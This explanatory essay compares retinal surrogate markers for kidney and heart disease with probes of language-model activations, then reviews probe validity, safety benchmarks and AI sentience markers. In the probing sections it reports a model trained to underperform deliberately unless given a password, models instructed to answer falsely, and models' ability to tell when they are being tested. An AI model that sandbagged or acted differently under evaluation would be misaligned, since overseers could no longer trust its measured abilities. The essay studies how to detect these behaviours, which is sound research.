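Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of RAS inhibitors on retinal microvasculature in DKD*, studied drugs that act on the same hormone system in patients who already had diabetic kidney disease. Eight patients took valsartan, which blocks the same receptor as losartan, and 19 took a drug that inhibits renin, an enzyme that starts the hormone's production. Before treatment and 12 weeks later, software measured the retinal vessels on ultra-wide-field photographs, which show much more of the outer retina than ordinary ones.

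The fractal dimension of the veins fell from 1.304 to 1.284. Among the 21 patients without proliferative retinopathy, the veins also became less twisted. The ratio of protein to creatinine in the urine fell slightly, while filtration hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that retinal changes could serve as a surrogate for monitoring the kidney's response to these drugs.

The data do not support that suggestion. The study had no control group, so the changes could reflect ordinary variation between two visits. The software also detected vessels poorly. In earlier tests on wide-field photographs, its overlap with the reference tracing was 0.61 for veins, where 1 is a perfect match. The published p-value of 0.039 for the fractal dimension is exactly what a correction for two tests would give, but the study measured 12 vessel features. Correcting for all 12 by the same method gives about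 0.23.

Another problem is that the veins became straighter with treatment, whereas before treatment, patients with straighter veins had worse filtration and more protein in their urine. A doctor relying on that earlier relationship would have concluded that the treated patients' kidneys were getting worse, although protein loss had fallen. Straightening of the veins did correlate with improvement in creatinine (0.41). But this was the only significant result among 60 such correlations, of which about three should be significant by chance, and it was no longer significant after adjustment for age, sex and baseline values. It therefore remains unclear from this study whether the eye and kidney improve together when these drugs are known to help the kidney. Finding out would require a randomised trial that follows both organs for years in patients at this stage.

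### When the eye and the heart move apart

Two large trials in type 2 diabetes show that judging the heart by the eye can lead to errors in either direction. ACCORD, whose main results appeared in 2008, assigned 10,251 people at high cardiovascular risk to a target HbA1c below 6 per cent or to a standard target of 7.0 to 7.9 per cent. After an average of three and a half years, the researchers stopped the intensive treatment because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a death rate 22 per cent higher (confidence interval 1 to 46 per cent).

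The retina responded well to the same treatment. In the ACCORD eye study of 2,856 participants, retinopathy progressed over four years in 7.3 per cent of those on intensive treatment and 10.4 per cent of the others. Anyone who judged the treatment by retinal photographs alone would have recommended it. But intensive treatment led to more cardiovascular deaths, despite fewer non-fatal heart attacks. Researchers have suggested low blood glucose, weight gain and the drugs themselves as causes of the extra deaths, but have not established any of them. The treatment acted on a cause shared by eye and heart disease, but it also had some other effect, so the eye was not a safe guide to the heart.

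In SUSTAIN-6 (2016), people taking semaglutide, a drug that lowers blood glucose and weight, had more eye complications but fewer cardiovascular events than people taking a placebo. The trial followed 3,297 people for about two years. Heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths occurred in 6.6 per cent of people on semaglutide and 8.9 per cent on placebo. New or worsening kidney disease was also less common, at 3.8 against 6.1 per cent. Serious complications of retinopathy, such as bleeding inside the eye or the need for laser treatment, occurred in 3.0 per cent on semaglutide and 1.8 per cent on placebo. If regulators had used the retina as a surrogate, they might have rejected a drug that protected the heart and probably the kidney.

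The most likely explanation is a difference in timing. Doctors have long known that a rapid fall in blood glucose can make existing retinopathy worse for a year or so before the long-term benefit appears. In SUSTAIN-6, 66 of the 79 people with eye complications already had retinopathy when the trial began. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, designed a five-year trial called FOCUS to measure the drug's long-term effect on retinopathy from photographs. Even if the early harm is temporary, a two-year trial that relied on the retina would have got the direction of the drug's effect wrong.

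### Drugs injected into the eye

The simplest way to separate changes in the eye from changes in the rest of the body is to treat only the eye. Doctors inject drugs such as aflibercept and ranibizumab into the eyeball to block vascular endothelial growth factor, which worsens retinopathy. In the PANORAMA trial (2021), 402 people with moderately severe to severe retinopathy but no new vessels received aflibercept or sham injections. After a year, retinopathy had improved by at least two steps in 65 per cent of people on one aflibercept schedule, 80 per cent of those on the other, and 15 per cent of those given sham injections.

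This is a larger improvement than any tablet has produced, but there is no reason to expect the kidneys to improve too, because the dose is tiny and the patient's glucose and blood pressure stay the same. If the injections do affect the kidneys, the effect may be harmful, because glomerular capillaries need the same growth factor to stay healthy. Patients who receive much larger doses of similar drugs for cancer can develop high blood pressure and protein in the urine. Doctors have also reported increased protein loss after eye injections, but individual reports can't show that the injections caused it.

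Local treatment also makes the retina a less reliable diagnostic readout. In the shared-cause model, a retinal score of 2 implies a kidney score of 1. If an injection lowers the retinal score to 0, the same rule implies a kidney score of 0, although the kidney has not changed. The biopsy studies that linked retinopathy to nephropathy can therefore mislead a doctor who examines a treated eye without asking about injections. A program trained on untreated eyes would probably make the same mistake.

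## Do a language model's outputs reveal its internal activations?

Researchers can compare a language model's answers with its activations far more easily than doctors can compare a retina with kidney tissue, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the comparison depends on a probe, which can fail in ways that a high AUC does not reveal.

### What a probe can and cannot settle

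A probe can score well without detecting the property it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, notes that a probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common each word is, which is correlated with its part of speech. It also warns that a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Even a simple probe can fit noise in its training examples. If researchers record 4,000 activation values for each of 2,000 statements, a linear probe can almost always separate "true" from "false" perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers should therefore judge the probe only by its score on new statements, where the AUC for coin-toss labels is about 0.5, no better than chance.

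Some shortcuts also work on new statements. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, found one in models instructed to answer wrongly. If a question has two options and the model is lying, the right answer is always the option it won't choose. A probe can therefore detect the planned output and pick the other option, and one such probe scored 0.985 out of 1. When Dingeto fitted the probe on questions the model answered honestly and tested it on questions where it lied, the shortcut failed and the score dropped to chance. A probe that contrasted the right option with several wrong ones passed the same test.

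Even if a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this by removing parts of the activations in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They studied a truth probe while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions falsely. A second network split the activations into 16,384 features, which the researchers ranked in two ways, by how much weight the probe gave them and by how strongly they influenced the model's choice between True and False. Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists reversed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent.

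The contrast was smaller, at 12, 8.5 and 1 per cent, when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. They had also selected the first group partly for its influence on the output, so some difference was expected. But the result shows that a probe can give a lot of weight to features that hardly affect the answer.

A model can also use information that probes detect only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, probes detected the count only weakly in the activations for the objects, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the last layers, probes detected the count accurately, but replacing the activations had little effect. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

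### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a model whose answers were useless although its activations were informative. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in 600 of the 1,200 trials. In the other 600, a single edit, such as negating the sentence or swapping two names, had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

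The researchers then used a probe on the model's activations to separate valid from invalid conclusions. The trials used 30 logical structures, and the researchers repeatedly trained the probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one. The probe achieved an AUC of 0.96.

Researchers can also take a measurement between the activations and the answer, without training a probe. This measurement, the margin, is the model's score for YES as the next token minus its score for NO. Its AUC was 0.89, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones. But all 1,200 margins were above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model would answer YES every time if it had to choose between the two words.

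For example, two valid conclusions might have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones 2.7 and 2.2. All four are positive, so the model answers YES four times and is right twice. The AUC is still 1.0, and a threshold of 2.9 instead of zero would make every answer correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold in this way and again tested it on structures they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. If the margins in each group follow bell curves of equal width, 81 per cent is about the highest accuracy possible with an AUC of 0.89, so the new threshold used nearly all the information about validity in the margin.

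Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The margins shifted to centre on zero, their ranking stayed largely the same, and accuracy rose to 81 per cent. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90 per cent, so reasoning probably did more than correct the threshold.

The correction is harder to apply outside an experiment. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked as well as fitting it, but only because the researchers knew half of the conclusions were valid. Someone testing a model for an unknown property seldom knows how often the answer should be yes. The fitted threshold also carried over only partly to other wordings of the question.

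In larger models of the same family, the probe added little to the margin.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

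Part of the probe's AUC comes from the wording of the conclusions, because an edit that makes a conclusion invalid can also make it sound odd. When the researchers removed the premises, so that nobody could judge validity, a probe still had an AUC of 0.82, and 0.93 for conclusions made invalid by negation. The fairest test uses invalid conclusions that have the same words as the valid ones but with the roles swapped. For these, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The model therefore did compute something about the logic, but the overall AUC of 0.96 overstates how much.

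### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information.

| | Margin | Probe | What could recover the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | informative | informative | a better threshold |
| Concealed | near chance | informative | access to the activations |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | nothing tested |

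"Concealed" means that the activations differ between valid and invalid conclusions, but the last step of the computation does not turn this into a difference between the scores for YES and NO. The word does not imply any intention to deceive.

To check that the method could also find nothing, the researchers designed a task in which the wording gives no clue to the answer. An ant moves around a grid, such as three units left and then two up, and the model judges whether it ends at the stated coordinates. Every false endpoint was the true endpoint of another path, so a classifier given only the coordinates had an AUC of 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance. For two or three moves, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

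Of the study's results, those on the short paths come closest to showing concealment, but even there the probe was only moderately accurate. The evidence for miscalibration is much stronger. Across 90 combinations of model, question wording and answer labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). "Absent" is the least certain of the three diagnoses, because a linear probe can miss information that a model uses, as it did in the counting models.

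One result fits none of the three categories. When the researchers asked for arbitrary labels, "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, which reversing every answer would correct but changing the threshold would not.

### When the text predicts as well as the probe

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and used two stronger models to judge whether these were correct. Ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness in the 4B model with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. These models usually failed by writing fragments, which any reader could see. Combining the probe with the visible features gave no improvement, so it had no added value, much like a retinal score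 that predicts heart attacks no better than age and sex.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of four models to classify users' requests by whether they needed outside information, whether they needed processing such as a calculation, and whether they changed something in the world. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three right in 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of cases. The same models, given four examples and asked to classify the requests in words, did so in 54 to 69 per cent.

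The probes' lead over a text classifier is a better estimate of what the activations contribute than their large lead over the models' answers. The probes and the classifier both learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 examples, while the models had only four. The classifier used only the words and letter sequences in the requests, without access to any model, and reached 86 per cent. The probes scored about 7 to 9 percentage points higher. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, they beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points, so the activations probably do contain more than the surface of the text. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information to choose tools.

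### Evaluation awareness in 11 models

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used both probes and models' answers to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Manek tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 400 prompts, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use. Each probe was the difference between a model's average activations on made-up evaluation prompts and its average activations on made-up ordinary prompts. For the output test, each model labeled the prompts "evaluation" or "deployment". The table shows five of the models.

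| | AUC of the probe | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |

The probe's figure was higher in ten of the 11 models, and in the other, Gemma 2 2B, the model's answers were slightly better. The two columns are comparable because when a model chooses between two labels for equally large groups, the AUC of its answers equals their accuracy.

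The widest gap, in Llama 3.2 1B, is the least reliable because only 60 per cent of that model's answers contained a usable label. Qwen 2.5 3B is better evidence because it labelled every prompt. But Manek did not measure the margin between the two labels. A model that always answered "deployment" would have an accuracy of 0.5, however well its margin ranked the prompts. The gap could therefore come from a bad threshold as easily as from concealment.

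The probe's AUC may also be too high, because Manek chose each model's best layer using the same 400 prompts on which its AUC was reported. Chance alone could not produce values near 0.8 this way, however. A larger concern, discussed in the next section, is that such probes may detect the format in which people write tests. Neither measure rose steadily with model size, so these results are a poor basis for predicting the behavior of much larger models.

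### Facts that a model does not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than any score based on its output probabilities. A bad threshold cannot explain a gap between the two rankings, because moving the threshold does not change the order of the answers.

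Researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It is easy to get wrong because BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma, the candidates were two correct answers ("Volvo", which it had produced, and "Volvo Buses", which the researchers added) and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability that Gemma would produce them ranked three pairs correctly. Scoring them by the probability that Gemma would call them true ranked five correctly, and a probe of its activations ranked all eight correctly.

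On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best output measure. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. That was true of their logic task, but Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe of the model's activations with similar output scores and found that the probe still did better, which limits how far the result extends. However, their probe had learned from about 2,000 other questions on the same four subjects (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), while the output scores involved no training. The probe may have learned which kinds of answer tend to be right. A classifier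 trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how much of the gap this explains.

The developers of OLMo 2 published its training data, so Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could check whether a fact appeared in it. The 7B model answered 87 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the subject appeared often in that data, and 54 per cent when it appeared only once. The probe scored 82 on the frequent subjects and 84 on the rare ones, so the activations seem to contain information about rare subjects that the answers do not show. The 32B model's accuracy on the rare subjects was higher, at 68 per cent. Ye and colleagues warn that probe scores and accuracy are not on the same scale, so the difference between 84 and 54 has no direct meaning. The probe might also detect only that an answer is wrong, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that this doesn't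 require knowing the right one.

A model that fails to state a fact can sometimes state it when prompted differently. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, since replaced by newer models, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning first, however, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions on 25 to 33 per cent of them. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may be able to state, in the right context, knowledge that seems accessible only through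 their activations.

A model that gets a question wrong can sometimes answer it correctly if its reply is started with the first token of the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors across 16 open models, on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. Starting with a random token lowered accuracy. But the correct token is also a hint, and a model might use it to guess a fact it had never stored, so a corrected error does not by itself show that the model knew the answer, as Sok and colleagues acknowledge.

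### After a negative output test

Suppose an evaluator asks a model in 200 conversations whether it is being tested, and it answers NO every time. If the evaluator can see the token scores, the easiest next step is to measure the margin of YES over NO. If it is clearly higher in the conversations that were tests, the answers failed because the margin never reached the threshold for YES. An evaluator who cannot see the scores can add worked examples to the prompt and check whether the answers begin to distinguish tests from other conversations.

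If the margin is near chance, the evaluator needs the activations. A probe would be evidence of concealment if it worked on new conversations and did better than a classifier trained on text alone. It would not show whether the model uses the information, because testing that requires changing the activations.

Activations can also add to what the outputs show. Dingeto examined a model that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a password, and tried to separate questions it answered wrongly because of this training from questions it could not answer. Measurements of the model's outputs separated them with an AUC of 0.85, activations with 0.89, and the two together with 0.93. In a model trained differently, the AUC was 0.86 for outputs, 0.85 for activations, and 0.90 for the two together.

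If both the margin and the probe are near chance, the evaluator should check that the probe can detect the property where it is known to be present. Villuri and colleagues did this by shortening the ant's path. Dingeto probed a model after training meant to remove its knowledge of cybersecurity. The probe picked the correct answer to 34 per cent of the cybersecurity questions the model had previously known, little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It still picked the correct answer to 68 per cent of such questions about biology. The probe therefore still worked, and the cybersecurity knowledge was more likely absent than present but undetected. But Dingeto notes that the probe cannot distinguish knowledge that training has erased from knowledge the model never had.

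## Shared causes in tests of language models

A probe's output or a model's answer can correlate with the property a researcher wants to measure for reasons that have little to do with that property. A model's answers may match its activations because all language models learn from similar text. A probe for evaluation awareness may respond to the layout of exam questions, and a safety score may rise because a model is more capable overall. A model may describe feelings because people do so in the text it learned from. Researchers can check for such causes more easily than doctors can, because they can rewrite a prompt or run the same test on another model, while doctors cannot change a patient's age.

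### Common training data

If models learn from overlapping collections of text, a test that seems to reveal one model's internals may reveal only what all the models share. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this, using word associations from eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The test covered 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun and picked the two most closely related to it from 16 others. In free association, it was given one noun and produced five words of its own. The researchers ran 17.5 million trials and counted two nouns as similar in a model's behaviour if they drew similar responses, as "dog" and "cat" would if both drew "pet" and "fur". They then measured how similar the model's activations were for the same two nouns and correlated the two measures across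 500,000 pairs. For comparison, they tried three other measures of word similarity that use neither the model's answers nor its activations.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Average activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText (word vectors computed from web text) | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
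| BERT (an older language model) | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 may overstate how much forced choices reveal about a model's internal organisation. A researcher studying how a ninth, closed model organises these nouns would probably learn more by averaging the activations of open models than by questioning the closed one. Free association did no better than FastText, which contains no information about the model.

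The average of the other models has the same role here as age and sex in a retinal study, so the next step is to measure what behaviour adds to it. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the similarity of activations for pairs of new words, the three comparison sources together gave an R² of 0.569. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised it to 0.587, a gain of 0.018. They also report that forced choice alone added 0.022, more than both kinds together. A noisy extra predictor can lower R² on new words, so free association may have lowered it by 0.004. That may not be the whole explanation, because when the researchers repeated the analysis without first subtracting each model's average activations, both kinds together added more than forced choice alone (0.010 compared with 0.004). The separate and joint figures may also be averages over different layers. In the main analysis, either gain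 is only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation that the comparison sources left unexplained.

Forced choices therefore reveal much about how language models in general organise nouns, but little about how one model differs from the rest. A classifier could still tell which of the eight models had produced a single noun's pattern of forced-choice similarities 99.96 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for free association and 12.5 per cent for guessing. But identifying a model is easier than measuring its activations, because the classifier could rely on a habit, such as picking words near the start of the list, that does not reflect how the model represents the nouns.

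Whether to adjust for the other models depends on which hidden state the researcher wants to infer, as it did in systemic sclerosis. If they want to know whether a model represents two words as related, adjusting for the structure it shares with other models removes part of what they want to measure. If they are looking for an association that only this model has, the correlation of 0.43 is almost irrelevant. The study also can't show that the models are similar because of shared training data, since they also share a basic design and the English language. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models of the same design on different text.

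### Prompt format

Researchers who build a probe for evaluation awareness usually take their test examples from published benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) and their examples of real use from ordinary chats. Benchmark questions, unlike chats, tend to have a rigid layout, often with lettered options. A probe that detects only the layout will separate the two groups almost perfectly.

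In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and layout of prompts independently. The study used four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, real chat requests as users wrote them, the same requests after another model had rewritten them as benchmark questions, and a group representing tests in a casual format. Devbunova fitted a standard probe on the two usual groups, 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chat requests of matched length, and a second probe on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

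| | Standard probe | Probe fitted on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by their layout in every group. When the chat requests were rewritten in an academic tone with their structure unchanged, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formality was not the cue. Fitting the probe on all four groups removed its reliance on layout and cut false alarms on the reformatted requests from 94.5 to 7.2 per cent.

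It is less clear that the second probe detects testing. Opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark called MuTual stood in for casual tests. These lines contain no test question by themselves, so the probe's score of 100 per cent suggests that it learned to recognise MuTual. Both groups of real requests came from the same collection of chats, which the probe could also have learned to recognise. Devbunova also tried the probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes classified every prompt as real use. The model may not have represented these prompts as tests, because they read like requests from malicious users, but the result does not support the idea that the second probe detects tests in general. A stricter study would fit the probe on some collections and try it on others, with every combination of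 purpose and format in both sets. The study also used only linear probes and one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### The wording of the contrast

Manek's probes for evaluation awareness have a related weakness. They contrast prompts that sound like an evaluation with prompts that sound like ordinary use, and there are many ways to write both. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings of each kind, paired them in all 36 combinations, and used the same tasks with every pair, so any difference between the resulting probes had to come from the framing.

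In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the framing of ordinary use could shift it from 0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies, one of them Manek's, had found trends in opposite directions, both within this range. Large correlations are common with only four models, but scoring noise alone doesn't explain these, because a pair that gave a rising trend on half of the scoring prompts usually gave one on the other half too. Positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other families of models.

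The identity of the model accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Much more came from models responding differently to different framings, so the ranking of the models changed with the framing. Adding test items cannot fix this. Averaging over about nine framings could make a ranking reliable, but only if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The 0.8 per cent estimate is based on just four models, and Noël found that the reliability of a single framing varied between families, though it was far below the usual standard in all of them.

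Manek's 400 scoring prompts also had the format problem. The tests were multiple-choice questions, while the examples of ordinary use were real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Noël therefore compared the published scores with those of meaningless probes, built by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the published AUC was 0.69, and the meaningless probes averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the prompts were formatted. The meaningless probes scored well above 0.5 partly because the method picks the best layer and counts a reversed ranking as a success. The two groups of prompts also differ so much in form that many directions separate them to some extent. None of the four models checked this way had a published score clearly above those of the meaningless probes under both formats. The models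 may still be able to tell when someone is testing them, but these scores are poor evidence of how well each one can.

### General capability

Developers often report benchmark scores as evidence that a model is honest or safe, but a more capable model may score higher simply because it knows more and follows instructions better. To measure this effect, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, reduced the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model. This score is the weighted sum of the results that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

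| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

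TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on GPQA (0.78), a graduate-level science exam. A developer could therefore get a higher TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on honesty, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On sycophancy, by contrast, more capable models did worse, agreeing with the user more often.

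The scoring formula alone can make a measure correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues used two measures of how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on the same set of questions. The Brier score, which also penalises wrong answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of the mismatch alone had a correlation of 0.20.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, they add little to the results of a capability test. The benchmark may still be accurate, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with capability. To measure what a safety score adds, researchers need to check whether it still predicts some other safety-related behaviour among equally capable models.

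*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether capability is a shared cause of scores on benchmarks of AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability with two exams, GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU. AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, had a correlation of 0.72 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Capability cannot easily explain this, because it was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance in the same models (0.08). But the first correlation is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is not evidence of safety in general.

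Capability can also distort a score in the opposite direction. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest of 18 models, although it was one of the weakest on GPQA. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can sort records of agents' actions into safe and unsafe, it recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records as harmless. A developer who chose it for its AgentHarm score might get an agent that is bad at its tasks and at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

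Correlations across models are usually based on very few models, which makes them unstable. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and the recognition of harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so 18 models provide less evidence than 18 unrelated patients would.

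Safety scores can agree for reasons other than capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation in eight safety benchmarks across 134 models, and three factors explained 77 per cent. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Much of the agreement between the first two may therefore come from a general readiness to refuse. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both, so researchers should include harmless requests in the comparison. The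 same readiness could explain some of the agreement between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance.

### Imitation of human text

Sentience, the capacity to feel, is a hidden state with no reference standard. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because it described a deep fear of being turned off. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch responded in an essay for Aeon, also carried by York University's YFile (2023). They argue that such statements are evidence of feeling in a person but not in a language model, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their feelings. It can therefore produce a convincing description whether or not it feels anything. They call this the gaming problem, which doesn't require any intent to deceive.

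Andrews and Birch start their argument from research on animals. Scientists look for many separate markers of pain, such as nursing a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus, much as a doctor looks for several symptoms of one disease. An octopus has not studied human descriptions of pain, so if it shows a long list of markers, the best explanation is that it feels pain. In machines, imitation undermines this inference, whether the marker is speech or other behavior. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient, built to train doctors, that responds to pressure on its body with pained facial expressions. These expressions are no evidence that the robot feels pain, although they are reliable signs of pain in people.

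Suppose that, without training on human text, a sentient machine would express a fear of being turned off in 10 per cent of conversations and a machine without feelings in 0.1 per cent. Hearing the statement would multiply the odds of sentience by 100. After training on human text, the machine without feelings might also make the statement in 10 per cent of conversations. In that case, hearing it would leave the odds unchanged. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) traces the same chain from human experience to human reports to training data, and calls for estimates of the evidence that take this origin into account.

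High blood pressure damages both the eye and the kidney, but human text may affect only what a model says, without giving it any feelings. Statements and feelings go together in people, but it is a mistake to assume the same link in a system that produces statements in another way. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that before comparing people with models on personality questionnaires, researchers should show that the same level of a trait leads to the same pattern of answers in both. Otherwise, a similar score may have a trivial explanation. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", reversing the second answer gives 2 and the average is 3, close to the human average on many such scales.

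Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker a machine can imitate offers no evidence, which is slightly stronger than their argument supports. If sentience made such a marker even a little more likely after training, say 12 per cent instead of 10, the marker would still be weak evidence. But nobody knows how to estimate either probability.

Another reply is that a machine could imitate one marker but not a whole set. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) accepts that the gaming problem is unsolved, but holds that clusters of markers from independent sources keep some value. The difficulty is that the markers may not be independent. Five independent markers that each triple the odds of sentience would together multiply the odds by 243. If all five come from the same training text, the other four may add almost nothing to the first, because the people who wrote that text showed all of them together.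 The reply works better when some of the markers concern how the system computes rather than what it says.

Andrews and Birch also want markers of that kind, but they think current theories of consciousness can't supply them, because scientists built those theories on evidence from humans. They propose studying animals in which sentience evolved separately, such as octopuses and crabs, to learn which features are essential. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, finds the case for animal research compelling but thinks it neglects the change from carbon to silicon and how sentience in a non-living thing might differ from an animal's. If the difference is large, markers taken from animals could miss sentience in AI. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes a more basic disagreement. People who think consciousness consists in the right kind of behaviour have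 nothing further to look for. Everyone else has a specific reason to examine the computation, since developers trained the model to imitate.

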